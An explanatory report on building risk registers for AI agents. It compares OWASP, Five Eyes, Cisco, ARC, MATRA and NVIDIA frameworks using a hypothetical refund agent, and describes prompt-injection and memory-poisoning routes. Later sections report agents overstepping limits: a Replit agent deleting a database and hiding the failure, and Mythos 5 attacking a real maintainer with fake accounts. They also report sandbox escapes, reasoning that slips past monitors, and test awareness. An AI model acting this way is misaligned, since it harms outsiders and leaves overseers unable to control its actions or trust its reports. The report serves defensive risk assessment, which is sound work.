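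ASI02 and ASI03 are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, a team can ask whether the agent was supposed to have the access it used. The refund agent is supposed to have access to the payment interface, so a wrongful refund belongs under ASI02. If the agent found an employee's password in an old email and used it to change a customer's details, that would be ASI03. ASI08 describes how far a fault spreads, so a team needs another entry to record where the fault began. In ASI09, as Resilient Cyber points out, a person takes the final action. The agent only gives that person bad advice, so logs of its tool calls may show nothing wrong.

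Some of the names vary between sources. OWASP's press release uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking", an earlier name for ASI01, and some of Sotiropoulos's slides use "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06. A register should therefore include each risk's code as well as its name.

### Least agency

OWASP recommends least agency as one of its controls for ASI02. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The security company ThreatLocker emphasises avoiding autonomy where it adds no value.

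Least agency extends least privilege, the older rule that a person or program should have no more access than the job requires. For the refund agent, least privilege would restrict the payment tool to existing orders and to the price the customer paid. Within those limits, the agent could still decide to refund everybody who asks. Least agency would also take that decision away from the model where the job doesn't require it. Many refunds need no judgement. An ordinary program can pay the customer if the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel within 30 days of the sale. The shop could use the model only to read the email and find the order number, and leave disputed claims to staff. A planted instruction might still cause the model to give the wrong order number, but it couldn't cause the model to make an exception to the refund policy, because the program and staff would apply the policy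 instead.

This takes staff time, which the shop presumably bought the agent to save. Sensible managers could also disagree about how much autonomy is "necessary". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider lower-risk solutions before giving a repetitive task to an agent, including cutting back or eliminating the task if it has little value. For example, a shop that lets customers keep refunded items worth under $10 doesn't need an agent to check whether those items came back.

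Least agency is a control, so it belongs in the response column of a risk table. Listing it as a risk would repeat the old OWASP mistake of putting a control among the vulnerabilities.

### The five classes used by the Five Eyes agencies

The six agencies come from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Their classes are much broader than OWASP's entries, and each class has a short scenario.

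Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or when somebody steals its identity. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the name of a trusted agent.

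Design and configuration risks come from choices people make when they set up the system. They might add a supplier's component without reviewing its privileges, check permissions only at start-up, or fail to separate one agent's environment from another's. The agencies illustrate this class with the attack that spreads from a scheduling component to the agents handling billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks include anything unexpected or harmful that the agent does. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a reboot. The class also covers deception, abilities the designers did not anticipate, and manipulation by attackers. The agencies put prompt injection here, so the class contains both attacks and mishaps.

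Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the scenario, a small coordination flaw makes agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread through the system.

Accountability risks make it hard to establish what happened and who is responsible. Several agents may each make part of a decision, and their logs may be huge, repetitive or scattered. Tools may also operate outside the monitoring system. The agencies also count inaccuracy as an accountability risk, because there is often no sign that a model has fallen back on its own faulty knowledge.

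The classes are useful for dividing up responsibility. For example, the people who manage access can take the privilege risks, and the system's architects can take the structural ones. The classes work less well for counting risks, because the same problem can belong in more than one. Unvetted components from suppliers appear under both design and structure, and hallucinations appear under both structure and accountability. The classes are also not detailed enough to use as a checklist. For threat modelling, the agencies direct readers to the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS taxonomies.

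### The same refund in three lists

Suppose hidden text in a customer's email makes the agent save the false note about a standing exemption from the returns policy. A few days later, the customer asks for a refund on an order that is too old to qualify. The agent retrieves the note and pays $180. When the shop investigates, it can't tell from the log which email the note came from.

| Step | OWASP's seventeen threats | OWASP's Top 10 | Five Eyes class |
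|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent save a false note | T1 Memory poisoning | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Behaviour |
| The agent treats the note as shop policy | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Behaviour |
| The agent pays through its own payment tool | T2 Tool misuse | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Privilege |
| The log does not show where the note came from | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | No entry of its own | Accountability |

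The two OWASP lists match for the first three steps, probably because OWASP built the Top 10 on its earlier work. They differ on the log, since only the longer list has an entry for poor logging as a threat. Resilient Cyber mentions logging among OWASP's controls for ASI09 and ASI10, but a team that works only from the Top 10 could easily leave poor logging out.

None of the agencies' classes covers memory, so the false note and the decision based on it both count as manipulated behaviour. The payment is a privilege risk because the customer used the agent as a confused deputy. A manager could use these classes to see that the shop has problems with manipulation, access and record-keeping. A tester would get more from OWASP's entries, which suggest specific tests, such as checking whether an email from a stranger can write to the agent's memory.

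The wrongful refund is a single event, so the shop shouldn't create a row for every code. The event is already in the register as "Agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow". It needs a new row under that name because the route, "False note saved to the agent's memory by an earlier email", is new. The codes can go in a category field, as "T1, T2, T6" and "ASI01, ASI02, ASI06". The missing log entry should have its own row, since it would hamper the investigation of any incident, including ones with no false note.

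Codes also make a poor basis for statistics, because the same incident can be classified differently in different lists. OWASP released both lists in the same month, but the longer one files the Amazon Q and Replit incidents under supply chain compromise (T17), while the Top 10 announcement uses Amazon Q to illustrate tool misuse (ASI02) and Replit to illustrate rogue agents (ASI10). A count of supply-chain incidents would therefore include both under the longer list and neither under the Top 10. Either category is defensible for Amazon Q, since the attacker tampered with the product before users received it and the planted instruction was meant to turn the assistant's tools against them. It's harder to see why Replit is under T17. OWASP attributes that incident to poor separation between testing and production, tools that ran without a sandbox, and prompts that nobody validated, none of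 which required a compromised supplier.

### Cisco's broader framework

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) is meant to cover AI systems of every kind, from image classifiers to groups of agents, and every stage from collecting training data to responding to incidents. Its taxonomy has four levels. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is how they go about it, a subtechnique is a more detailed version of the technique, and a procedure is the exact instructions and tools they use. The first release contains 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It doesn't count procedures, because they are too numerous and change too quickly.

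For instance, the objective "Goal Hijacking" (OB-001) has four techniques, including direct prompt injection (AITech-1.1). Separating the attacker's aim from the method avoids some of the confusion between OWASP's entries, several of which combine the two. However, Chang and colleagues warn that a technique often serves several objectives, even though their table assigns each technique to only one. The framework also has separate parts for MCP and for supply chains, and 25 categories of harmful content that a user might enter or a system might produce.

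The Cisco team argues that existing frameworks, including OWASP's Top 10s, each cover "only slices" of the subject. They rate OWASP weak on harmful content and non-text media, and give their own framework full marks throughout. Cisco sells AI security products, but the complaint has some substance. If the refund agent sent a customer racist abuse, neither of OWASP's agent lists would have an obvious place for it.

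OWASP's ten entries are also broader than the 112 subtechniques. ASI01 covers a hostile email, a false tracking result and a forged message from another agent, each of which needs a different test. A register based only on OWASP's entries could put all three in one row, with an attack vector too vague to test.

In OWASP's defence, a Top 10 isn't meant to be complete. OWASP (2025) presents the list as "a clear starting point" for reducing agent risks. In its longer list, too, OWASP deliberately leaves out threats that are not specific to agents and points readers to its other guides. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco sat on the Top 10's review board and praised the list as a foundation. This is a fair defence of the list, but a team that copies only those ten rows into its register will still have gaps. Completeness also has drawbacks. A small company that buys its model from a supplier would spend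 much of its time with Cisco's framework reading about attacks on training that it can do little to prevent.

### Which list for which reader

Developers and testers will probably get the most from T1 to T17. They can use the six questions to rule out irrelevant threats early and the scenarios to come up with tests. OWASP also groups the controls into six "playbooks", one for each question, with separate steps for preventing, detecting and responding to an attack. The list is harder for people outside security, who may struggle to tell intent breaking from tool misuse.

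The Top 10 is better for a first meeting about a new agent, or for a team with only an afternoon. Its ten entries fit on a page, and its incidents help people who have never seen an agent go wrong. It is less suitable as the only source of rows for an agent that can move money.

The Five Eyes guidance suits senior managers, particularly in government and critical infrastructure, who decide whether to use an agent and are accountable for it. It labels its advice as being for developers, vendors or operators, so a company that buys its agents can skip much of the material on building them. Cisco's framework is the most useful of the four for specialists who test systems by attacking them, and for large companies that run many kinds of AI.

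The shop could reasonably combine the lists. The developers would draft rows from the twelve threats left after the six questions and add ASI codes to help outside testers navigate the table. The head of payments would then read the agencies' section on accountability and ask whether the shop could explain a disputed refund to a customer or a bank.

Published lists change, so the register should also note which edition its codes come from. OWASP released its guide *Securing Agentic Applications V2* on 10 November 2026. It covers the design, development and deployment of agents, including access controls, protection while the agent runs, supply chain security and testing. OWASP's summary of the guide mentions no new or renumbered risks, and in December 2026 OWASP was still offering the December 2025 edition of the Top 10. The shop can therefore keep its ASI codes for now and use the new guide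 mainly to improve the controls in its response column.

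## Deriving rows from the system's own parts and capabilities

A published list of risks describes agents in general, so it can miss risks specific to one agent's job. The alternative is to list the agent's own parts and capabilities and ask how each could fail. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a method for doing this, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, the country's national guidance on agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

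A capability is an action the agent can take on its own, such as making payments or running code. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. A rule for each tool would also soon be out of date. If the shop changes payment providers, the refund agent can still make payments, so most of the payment rows still apply. People outside security can also understand a risk more easily when it starts from something the agent does.

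### Elements, failure modes and hazards

ARC divides an agent system into elements, which fall into three groups: components, design and capabilities. The capabilities have three subgroups of their own.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Components | Language model; tools; instructions; memory |
| Design | Architecture (how several agents connect); roles and access controls; monitoring and traceability |
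| Cognitive capabilities | Planning and goal management; delegation to other agents; choosing between tools |
| Interaction capabilities | Conversation in natural language; images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; internet and search access; operating a computer's screen and mouse; other programmatic interfaces |
| Operational capabilities | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

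That makes 20 elements: four components, three parts of the design and 13 capabilities. Each can fail in three ways, and GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* gives examples of all three. In agent failure, the agent performs badly, as when a customer-service agent starts refunding every complaint without checking because that raises its "resolution rate". In external manipulation, someone tricks the agent, for example with hidden instructions in an email. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks, is inadequate or is taken over by an attacker. For example, a compromised login service accepts forged credentials, so a shopping agent authorises fraudulent payments.

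The last two failure modes overlap. If an attacker takes over the tracking supplier's server and reports a parcel as returned, the attacker has manipulated the agent and the tool has malfunctioned. The overlap hardly matters when a team is looking for rows, because the risk goes into the table under either label, but it would matter if the team later counted incidents by failure mode.

The third ingredient is a hazard, which in ARC means the harm that results. Four of ARC's nine hazard categories concern security: data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access management. The other five concern safety: illegal activities (including help with weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation.

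None of the nine categories is plain financial loss. A mistaken refund fits best under "application", whose description includes unintended use of an application, but the head of payments would learn very little from that label. Khoo and colleagues offer the categories as an aid to finding risks and warn against treating them as a strict taxonomy. The shop can therefore use them as prompts and describe the loss in its own words in the impact column.

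### From 540 combinations to 46 rows

A valid row needs one element, one failure mode and at least one hazard. Twenty elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 combinations, a total that Khoo and colleagues don't calculate. Because one row can have several hazards, a team can go through the 60 pairs of element and failure mode and ask what harm could follow from each.

Many pairs don't describe a meaningful risk. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the instructions, which makes no sense because instructions are not a tool. They let the organisation decide which pairs to drop, and suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support.

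That test keeps the table short and limits speculation. But it also excludes attacks that nobody has published, and finding those is part of the reason for deriving rows. A team could instead keep a plausible row, note that it has no known case, and look at it again at the next review.

The draft register that Khoo and colleagues built in this way has 46 risks, and GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* matches them with 88 controls. These entries bear on the refund agent:

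| Entry | Element | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| RISK-006 | Tools | Tool poisoning by malicious actors |
| RISK-010 | Memory | Poisoned memory |
| RISK-018 | Monitoring and traceability | Inability to audit failures because decision traces are missing |
| RISK-031 | Official communication | Inaccurate promises or statements |
| RISK-032 | Business transactions | Unauthorised execution of transactions |
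| RISK-033 | Business transactions | Leakage of transaction credentials |
| RISK-044 | Files and data | Prompt injection through malicious files or data |

The entries still mix events, attack vectors and missing controls, and the paper's table doesn't record the failure mode or hazard behind each one. RISK-032 covers any transaction outside the agent's limits, whether an attacker caused it or the model made a mistake. A team would have to split it into several rows before choosing defences.

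The register also has gaps that the method would fill. It has separate entries for prompt injection through websites, on-screen content and files, but none for email, which is how most attackers would reach the refund agent. A team would find that route by pairing "conversation in natural language" with "external manipulation".

### Relevant risks and levels of control

The team then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and risks that reach both minimums need controls. In one worked example, a hypothetical research assistant has 38 applicable risks. Ten of them reach both minimums, and these need 17 controls.

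These totals show roughly how much the step removes, but they don't match the draft register. The list of ten includes RISK-053 and RISK-054, although the register stops at RISK-046, and a second example has 48 applicable risks. The figures probably come from an earlier, longer version.

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies the procedure to a real system of six fact-checking agents. The developers listed 35 risks and kept six. Four of those six concern prompt injection, which they had recorded separately under the language model, the tools, internet access and files. A drawback of going through a system part by part is that a problem affecting several parts produces several rows. Naming rows after events makes the repetition easier to spot.

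A minimum rating can exclude losses that matter to a small shop. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests that online retailers keep risks rated at least 3 for both impact and likelihood. On its sample scale, a loss below $10,000 rates only 2, so a wrongful refund of $180 would drop out of the shop's table. On money alone, it would take 56 such refunds to reach a 3. GovTech tells organisations to adjust the scale to their own circumstances, and a small shop should do so.

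Each remaining risk comes with recommended controls at three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls, such as logging all model inputs and outputs, without changing them. They should adopt Level 1 controls or adapt them sensibly. Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems and include recording the source of every change to an agent's memory. GovTech advises a "comply or explain" approach, so a team that leaves out a control has to explain why.

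The levels are not entirely consistent. Human approval for high-impact actions is at Level 1 when it guards against an unreliable model, but almost the same control, human confirmation for "high-impact or irreversible tool actions", is at Level 0 when it guards against misuse of tools. Whether approval is compulsory could therefore depend on how the team categorized the risk. For an agent that pays out money, the stricter version is safer.

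### Five rows for the refund agent

Thirteen of the 20 elements apply to the refund agent. It has all four components, as well as access controls and monitoring. It plans its own steps, chooses between tools, converses with customers, writes to them on the shop's behalf, makes payments, calls other programs and reads order records. It works alone, doesn't browse the web and can't run code. If the shop let customers send photos of damaged goods, a fourteenth element would apply.

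The 13 elements leave 39 pairs to consider. For comparison, 33 of the draft register's 46 entries apply before anybody rates them. These five rows come from pairs that the shop's table doesn't yet cover:

| Row | Element | Failure mode | Hazard | Nearest entry in the draft register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Instructions | Agent failure | Application | RISK-008, vague instructions |
| R2 | Business transactions | Tool or resource malfunction | Application | None |
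| R3 | Official communication | Agent failure | Misrepresentation | RISK-031 |
| R4 | Memory | External manipulation | Data | RISK-011, leaks between memory contexts |
| R5 | Business transactions | External manipulation | Identity and access management | RISK-033 |

Written out in the usual columns, with a control for each, they look like this:

| Risk | Description | Attack vector | Impact | Control |
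|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow | The instructions tell the agent to settle complaints quickly but don't say what evidence a claim needs. | None needed | The shop loses money on many orders before anybody notices. | The agent only proposes refunds. A separate payment program checks them against the policy and pays (Level 1). |
| R2. Agent pays the same refund twice | The payment interface pays but times out before confirming. The model sees an error and tries again. | None needed | The shop loses the second payment or spends staff time recovering it. | The payment software rejects a second refund for the same item (the shop's own control). |
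| R3. Agent promises a customer something the shop does not offer | Replies go out without review, and the model can misstate the policy. | None needed, though a customer could ask leading questions | The shop honours the promise at its own cost or faces a legal claim. | The agent uses fixed templates for refund decisions (Level 0). |
| R4. Agent discloses a customer's details to somebody else | The agent looks up old notes by the name or order number in an email, without checking who sent it. | Email quoting another customer's name or order number. The sender needs no access to the shop's systems. | The customer loses privacy, and the shop may have to report a breach. | The software keeps addresses and payment details out of memory (Level 0). |
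| R5. Agent reveals its payment key to an outsider | The agent's settings contain the key, and the model can include settings in a tool call. | Tool description on the tracking supplier's MCP server that asks for the settings. The attacker needs control of that server. | The attacker can issue refunds without the agent until the shop cancels the key. | The key works only for refunds on existing orders (Level 0). |

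R1 has the same event name as the shop's earlier rows on wrongful refunds. R1's separate payment program would also help with R5, because the agent would no longer need to hold the key.

The method can add rows that the draft register lacks. R2, for example, came from asking what happens when a payment tool malfunctions. The shop's payment engineers have probably seen double payments in ordinary software, which should be enough evidence to keep the row.

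### MATRA: working back from the harm

ARC starts with a part of the system and looks for the harm it could cause. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, start with the harm and look for ways to bring it about. Their method has four stages:

1. The assessor draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists the assets worth protecting.
2. The system's owner rates how bad it would be if somebody read, altered or blocked access to each asset. The serious cases become impact scenarios.
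3. The assessor builds an attack tree for each scenario. The tree splits the harm into objectives that an attacker must achieve, then into techniques, then into attack vectors that exist in this particular system.
4. The assessor estimates the likelihood of each vector and combines it with the impact to give a risk rating from 1 to 9.

An attacker has to achieve every objective but needs only one working vector for each. To prevent the harm, a defender therefore has to close all the vectors for at least one objective.

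Van hamme and colleagues try this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Their imagined user is a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and lets the assistant run commands, query the live customer database and answer support emails. They find seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them with high impact.

In one scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment, aiming to manipulate the model and extract other customers' data. Running the assistant's commands in a sandbox without network access leaves the risk at 9, because the assistant sends its messages from outside the sandbox. It can still email the data to the attacker or put it in an image link that the developer's chat app loads automatically. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer restricts who the assistant can email and also removes suspicious links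 from its replies. Even then, the injection is just as likely to work, because the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job.

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the model writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". The platform cancels paid bookings too and tries to refund them. Giving the assistant read-only access to the database lowers this risk from 6 to 3, but it would also stop the assistant from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which would still let the assistant cancel bookings.

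The ratings are expert judgements about an imagined installation, so they are weaker evidence than results from attacking a real one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a tree is only as complete as the assessor's knowledge and the catalogues they consult, which include OWASP's lists. The sandbox result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, though, because anyone who traces the ways out of the system can see that the sandbox leaves two open.

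The same exercise would improve R4. The refund agent can send customer data out in a reply or in a request to the tracking supplier, so a filter on replies alone would miss data sent to the supplier.

### NVIDIA's grid of components and impacts

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, sort risks by where they arise and how much harm they do. The team comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera. A selection from their grid shows how it works:

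| Impact | Tools | Model | Memory and storage | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tool misuse; choosing the wrong tool | Prompt injection; hallucination | Tampering with reasoning traces | Denial of service |
| Medium | None | Exposure of personal or confidential data | Memory poisoning | Misalignment |
| High | Chains of tool calls | Self-learning; deception | Database compromise | Stolen privileges; collusion between agents |

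The columns are a quick way to check that a table covers every part of an agent. The impact ratings are harder to accept. Prompt injection and tool misuse both have low ratings, yet they are the main ways the refund agent could lose money. Ghosh and colleagues say that some low-impact risks are still important to measure, and the same paper describes an injected instruction that makes an agent transfer a user's funds. One rating can't suit both a research assistant and an agent that makes payments. The shop could use the columns but rate the impacts itself.

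The wider framework uses other AI agents to attack and defend the system and to evaluate the results. Ghosh and colleagues tested the attack and evaluation roles on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from uploaded documents and web searches. They inserted hostile text directly at chosen points inside the system and measured its effect at three later steps. They ran 21 attacks five times each in 22 scenarios, for a total of 2,310 runs.

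Attacks hidden in documents or search results weakened between the first summary and the final report, with their average score falling from 0.38 to 0.17, where 1 means complete success. Harmful requests from the user did not weaken, scoring 0.42 at the start and 0.44 at the end. For four of the scenarios, the team added an instruction to the final step to leave out unrelated links and text. This roughly halved the scores, but all four scenarios still succeeded at least once.

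These scores measure what happens once hostile text is inside the system, but not how hard it is to get it there. A language model did much of the scoring, and it agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76.8% of a sample of 99 outputs. The assistant's tools could only search, so the results also provide little evidence about payments. The technique would still suit the refund agent. A tester could insert a false tracking result without breaking into the supplier's server, then check whether the model treats it as true, whether it requests a refund, and whether the payment software rejects the request.

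### What the work costs and what it finds

GovTech Singapore expects a central team to take six to 12 months to adapt ARC to a whole organisation, including trials on two or three systems. Its *Implementing the ARC Framework* says organisations can skip the adaptation and start with the draft register. For a single agent, a developer and somebody who knows the refund policy would probably need a few days to go through 39 pairs.

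In *ARCvisor*, Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025) describe manual assessments as slow and error-prone, and present a tool in which language models suggest an agent's capabilities and rate its risks for a person to check. In a small trial within their own organisation, every participant said it cut the time needed by more than half, but one reported that it had missed a capability. That mistake is serious because the table then omits every row that depends on the capability. If the tool overlooked business transactions, the shop's table would lack R2 and R5.

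The other two methods require more expertise. MATRA needs the system's owner, its technical documents and an assessor who knows how attackers work. Ghosh and colleagues needed engineers to modify the assistant, people experienced in attacking AI systems, and Lakera's private attack software.

Khoo and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested ARC empirically, so there is no measured evidence that it finds more risks than a Top 10 does. The refund agent example suggests how the two could differ. R1 and R2 would fit under OWASP's entry for tool misuse (ASI02), but someone reading that entry would be unlikely to think of a payment that times out. R3, the false promise to a customer, has no obvious place in the Top 10.

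The lists also include risks that ARC omits. None of ARC's 20 elements is a person, so nothing in the method prompts a team to consider overwhelmed reviewers (OWASP's T10). A team that adds human approval should list the reviewer as a separate element.

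## Recording harm that has no attacker or builds up over several steps

Rows R1 to R3 of the refund agent's table have "None needed" in the attack vector column. The entry is correct, but to prevent the loss, the team also needs to know what triggered the agent's actions, what access it used and who might have noticed. Two real incidents show how much an attack vector column can leave out.

### Two incidents without an attacker

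In the first case, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database in 2025 and hid the failure. No attacker had broken in or planted an instruction.

The second incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers gave agents a simulated computer network and a task such as finding a protected piece of data in it. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took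 unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

The "attack vector" column in a risk table is for how an attacker reaches the agent. Someone might mistakenly enter "fake accounts" there when the agent used them against somebody else. That entry would be right in the maintainer's own register, where the agent is the attacker.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so perhaps it had mistaken them for part of the exercise. Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission and let the model continue from there with simulated tools. Even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos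 5 continued the attack in every run. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The explicit ban greatly reduced failures, but three in 25 is still far too many for a control that protects money. The model's answers also differed from its actions, so asking the refund agent whether it would pay an expired claim is no substitute for testing it with one.

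### What "rogue agent" covers

Misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) is the closest of OWASP's seventeen threats to these incidents. In one of its scenarios, an agent gets a person to solve a CAPTCHA by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. As in the AISI case, the agent deceives someone to finish a task.

T7 doesn't cover every harm without an attacker, though. OWASP distinguishes T7 from hallucination and says the behaviour it covers comes from advanced reasoning, not random error. A refund agent that misreads a date has made an ordinary mistake, so T7 doesn't fit. Tool misuse (T2) and cascading hallucination attacks (T5) don't fit either, because OWASP defines both in terms of attackers. The team should still add a row for the mistake and leave the category blank.

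The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put both attacks and mishaps in their behaviour class, so a team that records only "behaviour" can't tell them apart. The scenario that introduces the class involves a malicious insider and firewall logs, so a reader could easily assume the whole class is about attacks.

Rogue agents (ASI10) is the most confusing label because, in practice, it mixes compromised agents with misaligned ones. OWASP's definition refers to malicious or compromised agents, but its project leaders illustrate the entry with Replit, where nobody had compromised the agent. In Safety Margins, Politano maps deceptive alignment (a model that appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't) and the subversion of oversight mainly to ASI10 and ASI09.

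If an attacker has compromised an agent, the team can shut the attacker out, replace the stolen credentials and restore a clean copy. If the model itself caused the harmful behaviour, a clean copy may repeat it because it contains the same model, so the team has to change the model, the task or the agent's permissions.

A broad label can be useful in the first hour of an incident, when nobody knows which kind of agent is involved and the response is the same either way. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines before it knew why the agents had acted that way. A register can use ASI10 as a provisional category, as long as the event has a plainer name, such as "Agent deletes a production database", and the "attacker involved" field is set to "unknown".

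### Four fields in place of the attack vector

For rows without an attacker, four fields can replace the attack vector: the trigger, the model version, the permission used and the oversight in place. The two incidents would look like this:

| Field | Replit | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Agent deletes a production database | Agent submits malicious code to an outside project |
| Trigger | Unknown; investigate the task and the prompts | Hard security task, which a faulty prompt made harder in some runs |
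| Model version | To be taken from Replit's logs | Claude Mythos 5, with the developer's cyber filters off |
| Permission used | Write access to live data, through tools without a sandbox | Open internet access |
| Oversight in place | Unknown; the agent's own answers hid the failure | General network monitoring, but no live monitoring of the test |
| Attacker involved | No | No |

The trigger is whatever came just before the harm, and it may not fully explain the harm. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt made it look as if no solution existed within the rules. But AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. No one had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders either, because testers had not previously thought such instructions necessary.

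Two incidents can involve the same permission but have different triggers. Anthropic has assessed four other incidents in which testers told its models they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them. AISI had deliberately granted access so that agents could download tools. Checking the network settings would help prevent another incident like those four, whereas AISI had to reconsider its decision to allow access and now requires a justification each time.

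The permission field also shows which rows to review when an agent gets new access. In a larger set of simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues looked at why models stopped before completing an attack. The reasoning of Opus 5 and several others mostly referred to the limits of the task or the harm. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the main reason was practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. A new tool can remove such obstacles. If the refund agent has never sent a voucher only because it has no voucher tool, its clean record is weak evidence of what it would do with one.

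The oversight entry should describe the checks that were actually running. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic afterwards, and a stranger's code review stopped the malicious submission. "Human review" would be a misleading entry because AISI had not arranged the stranger's review and couldn't count on one next time.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can miss harmful behaviour that the model justifies with bad reasons. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from a drive to complete tasks, though they had no access to the training details that might confirm it. They add that similar reasoning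 would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging the behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents. For the AISI case, the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. For the refund agent, checking the warehouse's records is safer than checking the model's explanation, because the model doesn't write those records.

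### Why the model version matters

Anthropic tested several of its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. In most of them, the model could complete the task only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. In 100 simulated security challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

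| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Not tested |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Not tested |

The sandbox rate for Mythos 5.2 was about a thirteenth of the rate for Mythos 5. A likelihood estimate based on one version could be badly wrong for the next, even if the shop changed nothing else. Kumari reports a closer comparison in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

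A good result on one behaviour may not carry over to another. Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code, but it went outside the sandbox in about a fifth of scenarios. Neither test involved refunds, and both put models in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, so the shop can't enter 3.1% as the likelihood of a wrongful refund. It can use the figures as a reason to rerun its own tests after every model update.

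The improvement may also be partly due to the models recognising that they are being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of AISI's simulated challenges, while newer Anthropic models mentioned one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much the newer models have improved and how much better they have become at recognising a test. Mythos 5.2 was not in that comparison, but Help Net Security reports that it, too, expressed suspicion of a test more often than earlier models did. The shop shouldn't raise its refund limit on the basis of a better score.

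A version number is not enough, because the same model can run with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. When those safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The field should therefore record the model that produced the output and the safeguards in force, and the software should log both for each run.

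### Harm that builds up over several steps

In a cascading failure, one component's error becomes another's input, and the damage grows as more components act on it. Both ASI08 and the agencies' structural class cover this. In OWASP's example, one agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then confirm the mistake and act on it. A single agent can also build on its own error if it saves a wrong conclusion to memory and later retrieves it as fact.

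In the AISI incident, agents became connected in a way that nobody had designed. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents found and used this material. A register that treated each run as a separate incident would not record that connection.

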